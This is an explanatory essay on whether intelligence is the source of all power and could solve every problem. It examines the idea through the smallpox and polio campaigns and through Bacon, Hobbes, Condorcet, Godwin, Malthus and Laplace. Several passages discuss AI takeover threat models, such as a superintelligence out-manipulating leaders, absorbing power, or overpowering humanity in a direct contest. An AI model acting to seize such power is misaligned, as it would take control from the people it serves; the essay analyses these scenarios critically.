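# The belief that intelligence is the source of all power and the answer to every problem

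## What the belief says and who states it

Many of the people who build, promote or fear advanced artificial intelligence (AI) assume that intelligence gives human beings their power and that enough of it would solve any problem. Intelligence here means, roughly, the ability to learn, reason and solve problems. Power means the ability to bring about what one wants, whether through money, authority, tools, allies or other means. The assumption is older than computers, but AI has given it practical importance because, if it is true, a machine more intelligent than people would be the most valuable or the most dangerous thing anyone could build.

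In 2014 the British newspaper The Independent published a short and clear statement of the belief, in an article by the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. "Everything that civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence," they wrote. Nobody could predict what people might achieve once AI magnified that intelligence, but an end to war, disease and poverty would be high on anyone's list. The idea travelled. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark directed, repeated it in an open letter that some 8,000 people signed, as Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, records while disputing it. Hawking used the sentence again near the start of a later essay, *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?*

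The four scientists went on to argue in The Independent that machines could be more intelligent than people, because no physical law prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than those in a brain. Such machines could then repeatedly improve their own design, a process that the mathematician Irving Good described in 1965 and named an intelligence explosion. The result would be a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every kind of thinking. The scientists imagined it outsmarting financial markets, out-inventing researchers, out-manipulating political leaders and developing weapons that people could not understand.

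This argument has two weaknesses. The claim that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence can be true and still show little about what extra intelligence would add by itself, because civilisation is also a product of human hands and a great deal of labour. The scientists also wrote that there are "no fundamental limits to what can be achieved", but the reason they gave concerns computation. Physics may well permit far better computers, but that doesn't show how much anyone could achieve with them.

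### Two claims and a ladder

The belief consists of two claims. The power claim is that more intelligence brings more power, such as the ability to out-manipulate political leaders, with no known limit. The solution claim is that enough intelligence would solve every human problem, including poverty.

Someone can believe that intelligence is the source of all power without believing that it is the answer to every problem, or the reverse. A machine might be able to defeat every army on Earth and still have no solution to a border dispute that both sides would accept. An adviser might work out exactly how to end a famine but have no means of getting the grain moved. *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay against building superintelligence, lists nine things that those pursuing it hope for but seldom say out loud, including cures for many or all diseases, fusion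 energy, mind uploading and superhuman planning. It then adds power as a tenth, which Aguirre thinks underlies much of the race.

Each claim also comes in several strengths, which form a ladder.

| Rung | Power claim | Solution claim |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence helps | Other things equal, cleverer people and groups get more of what they want | Better thinking makes most problems easier |
| It is the main factor | Intelligence accounts for more power than wealth, numbers, position or luck do | Problems persist chiefly because nobody has been clever enough |
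| It is sufficient | Enough intelligence would gain power from any starting point | Enough intelligence would solve any problem, whatever else was missing |
| It has no ceiling | Every further gain in intelligence brings further power | No problem lies beyond a sufficiently intelligent mind |

Hardly anyone disputes the lowest rung, and a few good examples are enough to establish it. Establishing the second also requires comparing intelligence with its rivals. The best evidence for the third comes from cases where intelligence succeeded even though money, tools or allies were missing. No past case could establish the fourth, which needs an argument about limits. François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring what AI systems can do, thinks that argument counts against the fourth rung. The economics writer Noah Smith reports on his blog, Noahpinion, that Chollet compares raising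 intelligence to making a ball rounder, while most people picture making a tower taller. Past some point the ball is already nearly round, and further work makes little difference.

### From one disease to every disease

In ordinary talk, people move from weaker to stronger versions of this belief without noticing. Smallpox is a good example, partly because believers use it themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn that superintelligent machines could destroy humanity, credits intelligence with the cure in his Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay *The Power of Intelligence* (2007): "one trick cured smallpox and built airplanes and cultivated wheat and tamed fire."

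People can move from a plain fact to this belief through a series of remarks that each sound like a restatement of the last. Edward Jenner observed that milkmaids who had caught cowpox did not catch smallpox, and in 1796 he created the first successful vaccine, according to WHO's *Smallpox*. Intelligence helped end smallpox. Saying that intelligence ended smallpox sounds like a shorter way of putting this, but it means that intelligence was the main factor, or even all that was needed. It is then natural to add that enough intelligence would end any disease, and then that nothing would be beyond it.

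The history solidly supports only the first remark. Jenner's smallpox vaccine was 171 years old when the World Health Organization (WHO) launched its intensified eradication programme in 1967, and the last known natural case came in Somalia ten years later. People had the central idea for nearly all of that time. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Preventing Disease*, the programme also needed a Soviet proposal for a global effort and Soviet donations of more than 80 percent of the vaccine. It also needed a freeze-dried vaccine that lasted a month, compared with 48 hours for the older liquid, and a new forked needle that used very little vaccine. The Center for Global Development puts the cost at $98 million from international donors and $200 million from the countries where the disease was still circulating.

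*Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, a paper on what malaria programmes can learn from smallpox, reports that vaccinators in Central Java had reached more than 95 percent of 23 million people by 1969, yet the province recorded over 1,700 smallpox cases that year, nearly all among the people they had missed. According to an insider's account in Healio (2013), the eradication programme succeeded only "by a very narrow margin", and its survival depended at several points on political events outside its control, even though smallpox was far more susceptible to eradication than any other disease.

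A believer can reply that freeze-drying, the forked needle and the later strategy of finding each outbreak quickly and containing it were all clever inventions. That is correct, and it supports the first rung well and the second reasonably well. It does not support the third, because the donated vaccine, the money and the political luck were not clever inventions.

The failure to eradicate polio supports the same point. In 1988 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, resolved to eradicate the disease by 2000. Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026) reports 42 cases of wild poliovirus in Afghanistan for the year up to late October, against 21 in all of 2025. Afghan health authorities attribute the rise to the mass return of refugees from Pakistan, the only other country where the virus is still endemic. Better thinking might have brought eradication closer. *Should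 there be a World Health Assembly resolution for malaria eradication?*, an opinion article, argues that planners drew the wrong lessons from smallpox, allowed themselves only twelve years and relied on a single type of vaccine. But polio vaccines have existed since the 1950s, and someone still has to get them to children on both sides of the Afghan-Pakistani border.

### Intelligence, knowledge, wisdom and power

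The slide is easy partly because people use four different words as if they meant one thing.

Knowledge is what a person or group has already found out, including skills that nobody has written down. Smith's example on Noahpinion is the German company Zeiss, which makes mirrors for the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. The mirrors are so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. The know-how for making them consists of countless small tricks spread across many employees, who do not always realise they are using them. Even a brilliant newcomer would have none of this knowledge. Smith thinks AI could gather it from cameras and sensors in factories, but he attributes this to AI's ability to process huge amounts of data quickly, not to raw intelligence.

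Stephen Hawking, one of the four scientists behind the 2014 article, evidently did not think that intelligence supplies everything. In a 2015 remark that Manchester University's *Stephen Hawking on A.I* quotes, he described the future as a race between the growing power of technology and our wisdom in using it. There would be no such race if wisdom, or judgement about what is worth doing, came automatically with the intelligence that produces the technology. Psychologists who study intelligence do not think it supplies everything either. Ian Deary, whom Cave quotes, wrote in his introduction to the field that intelligence tests do not measure creativity, wisdom, leadership, charisma or altruism, among other things.

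Power differs from all of these, since a person can hold a great deal of it through an office that others regard as legitimate. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) makes this point about presidents in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would go further and stop relying on the word "intelligence" in this debate. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they call it a "slippery" concept and break it into capability and power.

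Yudkowsky rejects this separation. In the MIRI essay, he makes fun of people who say that success takes more than intelligence, "as if charisma resided in the kidneys". He adds that people invented guns and money. He is right about charisma. Social skill is a mental ability, and nothing obvious prevents a machine from having it. Patel grants that a digital mind could have whatever skills a successful politician has.

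If intelligence has this wide meaning and covers everything that brains do, including charm and the invention of money, then the power claim is true of humans almost by definition (some formal definitions of intelligence come close to this). But a machine that excels at mathematics or programming does not necessarily have much intelligence in this sense. Money is also an awkward example for Yudkowsky, since by his own account it exists because people keep believing in it, and a single mind, however able, cannot supply other people's belief.

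### Who holds it

Enthusiasts and alarmed critics of AI often share the belief. Narayanan and Kapoor observe in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that utopian and dystopian visions both tend to treat AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. The 2014 article in The Independent contains both visions, since its writers thought AI might be the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. So does Yudkowsky's essay, in which he scolds readers for doubting that one process could deal with obesity, cancer and ageing, and then calls intelligence far more dangerous than electricity. Heads of AI companies make similar promises about disease, usually with less emphasis on the danger.

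Aguirre writes that much of the race to build superhuman AI rests on the idea that "*intelligence = power*". He calls the racers' motives misguided because he expects a superintelligence to absorb power instead of granting it to the company or country that built it. This objection doesn't dispute the claim that intelligence brings power.

Smith has written on both sides. In February, Smith (2026) wrote in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* that the coming of AI puts humanity's destiny mostly out of its own hands. Later that year, on Noahpinion, he argued that machines smarter than people had arrived and that daily life had hardly changed. He suspects that many intelligent people share a "widespread, tacit assumption" that the quality which set them apart from their peers is the source of all value. Such an assumption may explain why people so rarely state and defend the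 belief, but it has no bearing on whether the belief is true, since people whose intelligence has served them well may have noticed something real.

Few people explicitly defend the strongest version of the belief. Smith opens his essay with an example from fiction, Ian McDonald's "Verthandi's Ring", in which intelligence must become "the most powerful force in the universe" and physical laws must be subject to it. Defenders in real debates concede more. In a discussion of *against intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one of them agrees that superintelligence "is not literally omnipotence" but objects to the view that power has very little to do with intelligence.

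So an argument against omnipotence would not address what most of its targets believe. It is more useful to ask how strong a version of the belief a given argument requires. AI could overpower humanity without being omnipotent, because it would only have to beat human opposition. But anyone who promises that AI will end disease, war and poverty is assuming that nothing else stands in the way, which requires intelligence to be close to sufficient.

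### The five steps

The belief can also be laid out as a chain of reasoning. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly identified five assumptions behind the fear of a machine takeover: that AI is already getting smarter at an exponential rate, that it will become general-purpose like the human mind, that human intelligence can exist in silicon, that intelligence can expand without limit, and that once it does it can solve most of our problems. Kelly thought none of the five had evidence behind it. His doubts about the pace of progress have not held up well, since Smith describes AI models resolving mathematical problems that had been open for decades. But faster progress in mathematics does not settle the last assumption, which is the solution claim.

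Kelly's list starts with machines, but the belief has five steps and starts with ideas about knowledge and reason that people held long before computers.

1. Knowledge commands nature: whoever understands how things work can make them do what they want.
2. Reason can settle every question, including questions about how to live and how to govern.
3. Minds rank on one scale, so that it makes sense to call one of them simply more intelligent than another.
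4. Machines can climb that scale without limit, and so can pass the best human minds.
5. A higher place on the scale means more power.

The first two steps lead to the solution claim, the next two extend it to machines, and the fifth adds the power claim. A person can accept some steps and reject others. If minds do not rank on one scale, "smarter than humans" has no single meaning, and a machine could be far ahead of humans in some respects and behind in others. If only the fifth step fails, a machine could get the highest score on every test and still depend on people to get anything done. Each step has its own history and evidence, so this report examines them in turn, beginning with the idea that knowledge gives people command over nature.

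## Bacon, Hobbes and the idea that knowledge is power

The belief starts with the idea that knowledge gives people command over nature. Long before modern science, the Greeks told of the Titan Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods and gave it to human beings, and whom Zeus chained to a rock as punishment. The economic historian Robert Skidelsky, in *Frankenstein in Fact and Fiction* (2024), calls this "a peculiarly western myth" with no equivalent in other civilisations. That is doubtful if he means the theft of fire, since the Polynesian hero Māui also tricks a deity out of it. He may be right that only the West made the thief a hero of scientific progress.

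In *Prometheus Bound*, a tragedy traditionally attributed to Aeschylus, two servants of Zeus named Power and Force hold Prometheus down while the blacksmith god chains him. Prometheus later boasts that he taught people numbers, writing and medicine. The Greeks could evidently imagine someone who had mastered every art and still lacked power.

### Where the slogan comes from

Most people who quote "knowledge is power" credit Francis Bacon, the English philosopher and statesman who died in 1626. Bacon did write *ipsa scientia potestas est* ("knowledge itself is power") in the *Meditationes Sacrae* (1597), a short book of religious reflections, but he was writing about God's knowledge. Some believers held that God foresees people's sins without ordaining them. Bacon objected that this made God's knowledge extend further than God's power, when the knowledge is itself part of the power. An almighty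 creator may need nothing besides knowledge, but human beings need much more, and Bacon spent much of his later work explaining what.

Bacon makes his argument about human beings in *Novum Organum* (1620), a handbook for a new way of doing science. "Human knowledge and human power meet in one," he writes in the third of its numbered aphorisms, because nobody can produce an effect without knowing its cause. Once known, a cause becomes a rule for action. Someone who finds that a certain heat melts a certain metal, for example, knows to apply that heat when they want the metal liquid. And since people cannot choose which causes have which effects, they can command nature only by obeying it.

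Read strictly, Bacon's claim is that power requires knowledge, which is much weaker than claiming that knowledge is enough to give power. He conceded that people can know the heavenly bodies but cannot change them. Astronomers can now predict an eclipse to the second but cannot delay it. Bacon also thought that anyone who knew what made gold yellow, heavy and malleable, and how to produce each property, could turn another substance into gold. Physicists have since learned what makes an atom gold and have used particle accelerators to turn other metals into gold, but only in tiny amounts and at far greater expense than the gold is worth.

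People can also produce an effect without understanding it deeply. Edward Jenner vaccinated against smallpox about a century before anyone identified a virus. Bacon answers this fairly well. He says that someone who knows only the immediate cause can succeed with materials similar to those already tried, while someone who knows the underlying law can do things nobody has done before. The history of vaccines fits this, since doctors had no vaccine for any other human disease until Louis Pasteur's rabies vaccine of 1885, by which time researchers were learning that microbes cause disease.

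### Method before brilliance

Bacon did not expect this knowledge to come from cleverer people. In his preface, he imagines men trying to move a huge obelisk with their bare hands. When they fail, they send for more men, then keep only the strongest, then train those as athletes. A sober onlooker would think them madder at each stage, because they need machinery. Bacon thought philosophers made the same mistake when they hoped for great things from more thinkers, sharper minds or better training in logic.

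Bacon's own remedy was to observe, experiment, arrange the results in tables and work slowly from particular cases to general laws. In aphorism 61 he writes that this method leaves little to "the acuteness and strength of wits" and places all minds nearly on a level. He compares it to using a pair of compasses, with which almost anyone can draw a circle that would otherwise require a steady hand. He adds that a fast runner on the wrong road only goes further astray. He attributed his own contribution more to good luck than to ability.

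The French philosopher René Descartes thought much the same. He opens his *Discourse on the Method* (1637) by saying that good sense is the most evenly shared thing in the world, and he too prefers the slow walker on the right road to the runner who leaves it. In the last part he hopes for a practical science that would let people use fire, water and air as craftsmen use their materials, and so make themselves, "as it were", the masters and possessors of nature. He hoped above all for better medicine. He thought that with enough knowledge of causes, people might escape countless illnesses and perhaps even the weakness of old age, which enthusiasts still expect AI to achieve. The two obstacles he named were the shortness of life and the lack of experiments, not a lack of intelligence.

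Both men exaggerated how far method makes up for differences in ability. Isaac Newton's contemporaries had much the same data as he did, but they did not work out the laws of motion. Instruments do make up for some of the difference. Anyone with a cheap telescope can see the moons of Jupiter, which Aristotle could not see despite his ability.

Bacon described what organised science might look like in *New Atlantis*, an unfinished story that came out after his death and is free to read at Project Gutenberg. Sailors reach an unknown island with a research institute called Salomon's House, which studies causes and aims at "the effecting of all things possible". It has caves six hundred fathoms deep, towers half a mile high, furnaces, orchards and animals for dissection. Its thirty-six fellows divide the work like this:

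| Fellows | Task |
|---|---|
| 12 | Travel abroad under false nationalities to collect books and experiments |
| 3 | Gather experiments from books |
| 3 | Gather experiments from crafts and other practices |
| 3 | Try new experiments of their own choosing |
| 3 | Arrange the results in tables |
| 3 | Look for practical uses |
| 3 | Plan further, deeper experiments |
| 3 | Carry those experiments out |
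| 3 | Turn the discoveries into general principles |

Only three of the thirty-six fellows do the work people usually associate with genius, and a large staff of apprentices and servants supports all thirty-six. Bacon apparently saw nothing sinister in having the fellows swear an oath of secrecy and decide which discoveries to reveal, sometimes keeping them even from the state.

Bacon's hopes were as large as any in the AI debate. He thought that if someone could simply tell inquirers the facts of nature, they would discover all causes and sciences within a few years. If people spent on sound studies even a small part of what they waste elsewhere, he wrote, "there is no difficulty that might not be overcome". That comes close to the strongest form of the solution claim. But he thought inquirers still lacked a vast collection of observations and experiments, and he warned that gathering it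 would take much labour and expense.

People who expect great things from AI can still claim Bacon as an ancestor. He wanted the mind guided at every step and its business done "as if by machinery", and a computer helps the mind much as a pair of compasses helps the hand. An AI that designs experiments and interprets their results would fit well in Salomon's House. An AI expected to reach the answers by intelligence alone, without new observations, would be closer to the strong men trying to move the obelisk by hand.

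### Hobbes and the small power of science

Thomas Hobbes, who had once served Bacon as a secretary, agreed that the purpose of knowledge was power, but thought knowledge brought little of it. The exact phrase *scientia potentia est* ("knowledge is power") seems to appear first in the 1668 Latin edition of *Leviathan*, his major work of political philosophy, where he adds *sed parva* ("but a small one"). The English edition of 1651 likewise calls the sciences "small power".

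The remark comes in chapter 10, where Hobbes defines power as a person's present means of getting some future good. LitCharts' *Leviathan*, a study guide, describes his two kinds of power. Natural powers are qualities of body or mind, such as strength and prudence. People acquire instrumental powers, such as wealth and friends, through their natural powers or through luck. Hobbes considers the greatest human power to be that of many people united by consent, as in a state.

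Hobbes thought science a small power because so few people could recognise it. Few people have any scientific knowledge, those who do have it about only a few things, and only someone who has learned some can recognise it in others. A general known for winning attracts followers, who make the general stronger, but a mathematician with a new theorem attracts hardly anyone. Hobbes counted fortifications and engines of war as power, since anyone can see what they do, but he observed that the public credits the craftsman who builds them and overlooks the mathematics behind them.

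Field (2014), in *Hobbes and the Question of Power*, argues that Hobbes's early works equate a person's power with the natural faculties of strength, wit and knowledge. In those works, riches and high office deserve honour only as signs of the faculties that won them. By the time of *Leviathan*, in Field's reading, Hobbes thought a person's power depends on other people and may have nothing to do with natural ability. His early view is not quite the belief that intelligence is the source of all power, because it includes physical strength, but it shares the assumption that power comes from within the individual, which Hobbes later gave up.

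Hobbes also held an idea that supports the other side, that one person's power counts only so far as it exceeds the power of whoever resists. Field illustrates this with two people racing to grab an apple, where the slower runner's speed is useless. If power works this way, an AI could take everything in a direct contest without being vastly better than its opponents. How much this should worry people depends on whether the AI faces a single opponent or a state that can call on millions of people.

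Hobbes opens *Leviathan* by comparing the state to an artificial man. Its counsellors serve as its memory because they supply what it needs to know, but they don't give the orders. The career of John von Neumann, the Hungarian-born mathematician who helped develop the atomic bomb and the electronic computer, fits this description. As Skidelsky recounts, he sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission and favoured a surprise nuclear attack on the Soviet Union before it had weapons of its own, but no president ordered one. Hobbes underrated what science would be able to do, since the bomb greatly increased human power. But that power went to the governments that employed the physicists, much as he would have expected. People who now argue that power rests on authority and trust make a similar point.

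### Adam's lost dominion

Bacon believed that people had a right to command nature because God had given it to them. At the end of *Novum Organum*, he wrote that man lost both his innocence and his dominion over creation in the Fall. He thought religion could partly repair the first loss, and "arts and sciences" the second.

The historian David Noble put such passages at the centre of *The Religion of Technology* (1997). He argued that Western technology grew out of a Christian hope that the practical arts could help restore the likeness to God that Adam had lost. He traced this hope from the ninth century through Bacon to nuclear weapons, spaceflight, genetic engineering and AI.

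The evidence is strong for Bacon, at least. In *Trinitarian Roots of Francis Bacon's Pragmatism* (2019), Artis argues that Bacon linked power, wisdom and love to the three persons of the Trinity and wanted to recover all three in human beings. In *The Advancement of Learning* (1605), which Artis quotes, Bacon wrote that the angels fell by aspiring to God's power and man by aspiring to God's knowledge. He held that only love could never be excessive, and that knowledge without love had something venomous in it. Noble's longer story is harder to establish, because a modern engineer can want to cure a disease without thinking of Adam.

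The religious origin of Bacon's idea helps to explain why he was so sure that people would use their new power well, though it does not make the idea false. He wrote that discoveries bring benefits "without causing harm or sorrow to any", yet a few paragraphs later he named gunpowder as one of the three discoveries that had changed the world most. To anyone who worried about misuse, he replied that "sound reason and true religion" would govern how people used the power. People who share Bacon's ambition without his religion need another reason for the same confidence.

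### Mastery of nature and mastery of people

C. S. Lewis, a Christian like Bacon, thought Bacon's confidence was misplaced. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), he argued that humanity's so-called power over nature is really the power of some people over others, with nature as the instrument. He also compared Bacon to Faustus, the scholar in Christopher Marlowe's play who sells his soul to the devil. *The New Atlantis of Francis Bacon*, an essay in Bacon's defence, answers that Bacon relied on God's promise of dominion and that humans have been subjecting nature to their will throughout history. The essay responds to the comparison with Faustus but doesn't address Lewis's question about who ends up holding the power.

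Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno, German philosophers who had fled the Nazis, went further in *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (1947), which starts from Bacon. They argued that to master nature, people learn to see it as material to measure, predict and use. People are part of nature too, so those in charge come to see workers and subjects the same way. Their best-known example is Odysseus sailing past the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He stops his rowers' ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast. He outwits the Sirens, but only by commanding men who hear nothing and simply row, and by giving up his own freedom to move.

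European colonialism offers some support for this. Cave writes that the colonial powers conquered other peoples with superior technology and then cited that technology as proof that they deserved to rule. Cave adds that critics in Horkheimer and Adorno's tradition also blame the will to master nature for the environmental crisis, and see the hope that better tools will fix the crisis as another example of that will.

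Defenders can reply that the same project gave people longer lives and fewer famines. Worldwide life expectancy has risen from just over 30 years in 1900 to more than 70 today, in large part because of vaccines, clean water and better harvests. Rejecting the mastery of nature altogether would mean rejecting these advances too.

Sometimes the same person did both good and harm. In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber showed how to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and fertiliser made this way now helps feed roughly half of humanity. In 1915 he directed the first large chlorine gas attack, at Ypres. Horkheimer and Adorno were right that knowledge of nature can turn into a weapon against people. They are less convincing when they make this sound inevitable, since farmers can use fertiliser without anyone being led to use poison gas. But knowing how to make fertiliser didn't guarantee that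 people would have enough to eat, either. The deadliest famine on record struck China between 1959 and 1961, half a century after Haber's discovery, and government policy was largely to blame.

Bacon would probably have said that government needed his method too, since he said it covered ethics and politics as well as nature. He planned tables of observations on anger, fear and shame like those he was making for heat and cold. Later thinkers, including Condorcet and Laplace, went much further in applying the method to ethics and politics.

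## The Enlightenment idea that reason can solve every problem

Many thinkers who carried Bacon's ambition into ethics and politics shared a belief that Isaiah Berlin, a twentieth-century historian of ideas, summarized in three propositions. They held that every real question has one true answer, that people can find it by a method others can learn, and that all the true answers fit together, so anyone who knew them all would know how to live and how to run a society. Berlin found these propositions in most Western thought since Plato. Thinkers of the Enlightenment, the eighteenth-century movement to replace tradition and religious authority with reason, were confident that they already had the method because it had worked so well in mathematics and physics.

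If all three propositions are true, the solution claim follows fairly directly. A social problem is then a question nobody has answered yet, and better thinking should eventually answer it.

### Settling disputes by calculation

Around 1677 the German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz argued in *The True Method* that mathematicians agree much more than other scholars because they can easily check their work. Someone who doubts that 1,677 times 365 makes 612,105 can add up the digits of each number until one digit is left, instead of laying out 365 piles of stones. This check is known as casting out nines. The first number gives 3 and the second gives 5. Their product is 15, which gives 6, and 612,105 also gives 6. A mismatch would have proved the answer wrong, but the check can't quite prove an answer right because it misses swapped digits.

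Leibniz wanted to settle questions in law, medicine and metaphysics by calculation. He planned to give every simple idea a symbol and to build complex ideas by combining the symbols. In papers from 1679 he tried using numbers as the symbols. If "animal" is 2 and "rational" is 3, then "human", which philosophers defined as "rational animal", is 2 × 3, or 6. All humans are animals because 6 is divisible by 2. Two people who disagreed about anything could then take up their pens, and one would say, "Let us calculate, sir." Couturat (2012), in *The Logic of Leibniz*, quotes Leibniz calling the system an infallible "judge of controversies". Leibniz also thought it would strengthen reason as much as the telescope had strengthened sight.

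But he saw limits to what the calculation could do. It would yield only what followed from the available information, which people would always need experience to supply. Where facts were lacking, it would show which conclusion was most probable. "That is everything reason can do," he wrote. He also thought it would still be up to people to become happy once they had this instrument.

Leibniz guessed that a few well-chosen people could finish the work in five years, but by 1706 he was telling the Electress Sophia of Hanover that he might never manage it. Part of the plan has since come true, because mathematicians can now write proofs in languages that a computer checks line by line. But the list of simple ideas failed. Two people can agree on every step of a calculation about whether a tax is just and still disagree about the answer, because they started with different ideas of justice.

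### Condorcet's argument from past progress

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and politician, wrote the most famous statement of the solution claim, *Outlines of the Historical View of the Progress of the Human Mind*, while hiding from arrest during the French Revolution. He died in a prison cell in 1794, and the book came out the following year, according to the University of St Andrews' page on it. English speakers usually call the book the *Sketch*.

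Its last chapter, *10th Epoch. Future Progress of Man*, starts from the idea that scientists can predict events because the laws of nature are constant. Condorcet saw no reason why the human mind should be an exception. If the mind's history shows steady improvement, he argued, people can project it forward, with no more certainty than the evidence allows. He hoped for equality between nations, equality within them and real improvement in human beings themselves, and he concluded that "nature has fixed no limits to our hopes".

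Condorcet considered the objection that knowledge would eventually grow too large for any mind to master. He replied that people keep finding simpler ways to state what they know, so a young man leaving school in the 1790s could know more mathematics than Newton had discovered through genius. He also thought that barely one in fifty talented people received the education they needed, even in the most enlightened countries, so better schooling would produce many more scientists. He suggested at the end that education might improve people's inherited faculties too, but his main argument did not require human intellect to improve. Like Bacon, he expected progress to come from method and from the number of people using it.

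Condorcet's argument is weaker for morals than for science. He thought that people harm others mostly because they misunderstand their own interests or live under bad laws. He therefore expected better moral and political science to make them behave better, because he believed nature had joined truth, happiness and virtue "by a chain which cannot be broken". But a successful swindler may understand everyone's interests perfectly well. Condorcet's stronger answer was that good laws could bring each person's interest into line with the common interest. People who profit from the existing laws, however, will try to block better ones.

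His predictions were mixed. He expected slavery to end, women to gain equal rights, and savings schemes based on the mathematics of life expectancy to support the old. Much of that has happened in many countries. He also expected nations to come to regard war as the worst of crimes. Although he condemned Europe's treachery and contempt towards other races, he wrote calmly that European settlers would "civilize or cause to disappear" the peoples still living on large parts of the American continent.

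Condorcet claimed less than people often suppose. Keith Michael Baker, who translated Condorcet's *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind* (2004), usually avoids "perfectibility" because it suggests absolute perfection to a modern reader, and he prefers "betterment". Condorcet also distinguished two meanings of indefinite progress. Suppose medicine adds ten years to the average life in one century and half as much in each century after that. Lives will keep getting longer, but the total gain will never reach twenty years. If medicine instead adds one year every century, the total will eventually pass any number. Condorcet admitted he didn't know which pattern applied to the length of life or to human improvement in general. A long record of past progress can't show which pattern holds, because both produce gains in every century.

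### Godwin and the power of mind over matter

The English writer William Godwin went further. He was the founder of philosophical anarchism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* (2000), and believed that the spread of knowledge would gradually make government unnecessary. In *An Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793), he took up Benjamin Franklin's conjecture, which he called sublime, that "mind will one day become omnipotent over matter". He asked why, if mind could rule all other matter, it could not also rule our own bodies.

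Godwin's evidence was mostly everyday experience. He argued that good news can help a sick person recover, and that a twenty-mile walk exhausts a bored man but leaves an eager one fresh. If the will already has a little power over the body, he reasoned, and if mind keeps improving, this power will grow beyond any limit we can set. He thought people might become immortal, although they would first have to do away with sleep. He also predicted an end to war, crime, government, disease and melancholy, and thought some people then living might see war and government partly abolished.

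The evidence that Franklin predicted the omnipotence of mind is thin. Godwin's footnote cites only the conversation of a Dr Price, whose nephew remembered hearing him repeat the remark. Franklin certainly thought along similar lines. In a letter of 1780, *To Joseph Priestly*, he told the chemist Joseph Priestley that nobody could imagine how far human power over matter might go in a thousand years. People might remove the weight from heavy objects so they could move them easily, and cure every disease, including old age. But he expected decent behaviour to come less easily than mastery of matter. In the next sentence he wished that "moral Science were in as fair a Way of Improvement" and that men would stop being wolves to one another.

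Godwin later retreated a little. In the revised *Political Justice*, he says that Franklin seems to have meant labour-saving machines, and that it would be idle to talk of absolute immortality. He also notes that Bacon and Condorcet expected longer life to come from better techniques, whereas he expected it from the direct action of an improved intellect. He offered this only as a conjecture, but it has aged much worse than Condorcet's hopes for medicine. Of all these writers, Godwin comes closest to the view that intelligence is sufficient by itself.

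In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), the English clergyman Thomas Malthus gave a good reply to the story about the walk. He recalled coming home fresh after a day's shooting with plenty of game and tired after a day with none, but his legs were equally stiff the next morning.

### Malthus's arithmetic

Malthus's main objection was that if reason made everyone prosperous, people would have more children and would soon need more food than farmers could grow. He argued that an unchecked population doubles at regular intervals (1, 2, 4, 8), while food production at best increases by the same amount each time (1, 2, 3, 4). He took 25 years as the interval because the population of the United States had doubled in about that time. He put Britain's population at seven million and assumed that there was just enough food for them.

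| Years from the start | Population if nothing checks it (millions) | People the food could support (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 25 | 14 | 14 |
| 50 | 28 | 21 |
| 75 | 56 | 28 |
| 100 | 112 | 35 |

Malthus calculated that if population grew unchecked, Britain would have 77 million people without food after a century, and the ratio of population to food worldwide would be 512 to 10 after 225 years. He did not think population would ever grow that large, because hunger, disease and vice would always limit it to what the food supply could support. He therefore thought most people would stay poor however clever their rulers became.

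By 2023, when those 225 years ended, the world had roughly eight times as many people as in 1798, and on average they ate better. The world's cereal harvest more than tripled between 1961 and 2021. If food had increased by equal steps, as Malthus assumed, it would have grown by about a third. Farmers had artificial fertiliser, tractors and better seeds, and they had also ploughed up a great deal of new land. Population did not grow as he assumed either, because people chose to have fewer children as they grew richer and more of their children survived. Women now have a little over two children each on average, compared with about five in 1950.

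Condorcet had more or less foreseen this. He thought people would come to feel a duty to give future children happiness, not merely existence, and would limit their numbers before food ran out. Malthus thought he was hinting at promiscuity or something equally unnatural.

Malthus's failed prediction is one of the optimists' best cases. He worked out a limit from the methods of his day, and people then invented other methods. His failure is a good reason to distrust estimates of what humanity can achieve that assume it will learn nothing new. It is weaker evidence that thinking alone was enough, because the food also required coal, steel, land and a great deal of labour, and smaller families depended on millions of couples wanting them. Malthus's account also fits much of the history before 1798 rather well, since extra food then tended to feed more people at about the same standard of living.

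Malthus also argued that a limit can exist even if nobody can say exactly where it is, and his failed forecast doesn't weaken that argument. His example was the breeding of Leicestershire sheep for small heads and short legs. Nobody could say exactly how small those might become, but it didn't follow that breeders could go on until the sheep had no heads or legs at all. Malthus accused Condorcet of confusing an unknown limit with no limit. This is a little unfair to Condorcet, who had explained the difference himself, but the criticism applies to Godwin and to anyone who argues that intelligence can achieve anything because it has already achieved a lot.

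### What Laplace's intelligence was for

The best-known image of unlimited reason comes from the French mathematician and astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814). He imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of everything in the universe at one instant, and that could analyse all of it. It could describe the largest bodies and the lightest atom with one formula. To this intelligence, "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the future as clearly as the past. Later writers named it Laplace's demon.

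Laplace imagined this intelligence to explain why human beings need probability, the subject of his book, though people often quote the passage as a boast about science. He thought astronomy gave a "feeble idea" of it. His example was Halley's comet, which had terrified Europe in 1456. By 1759 the mathematician Alexis Clairaut could calculate its return in advance, allowing for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn, though the comet arrived a few weeks early. But Laplace immediately added that the human mind will always remain "infinitely removed" from such an intelligence.

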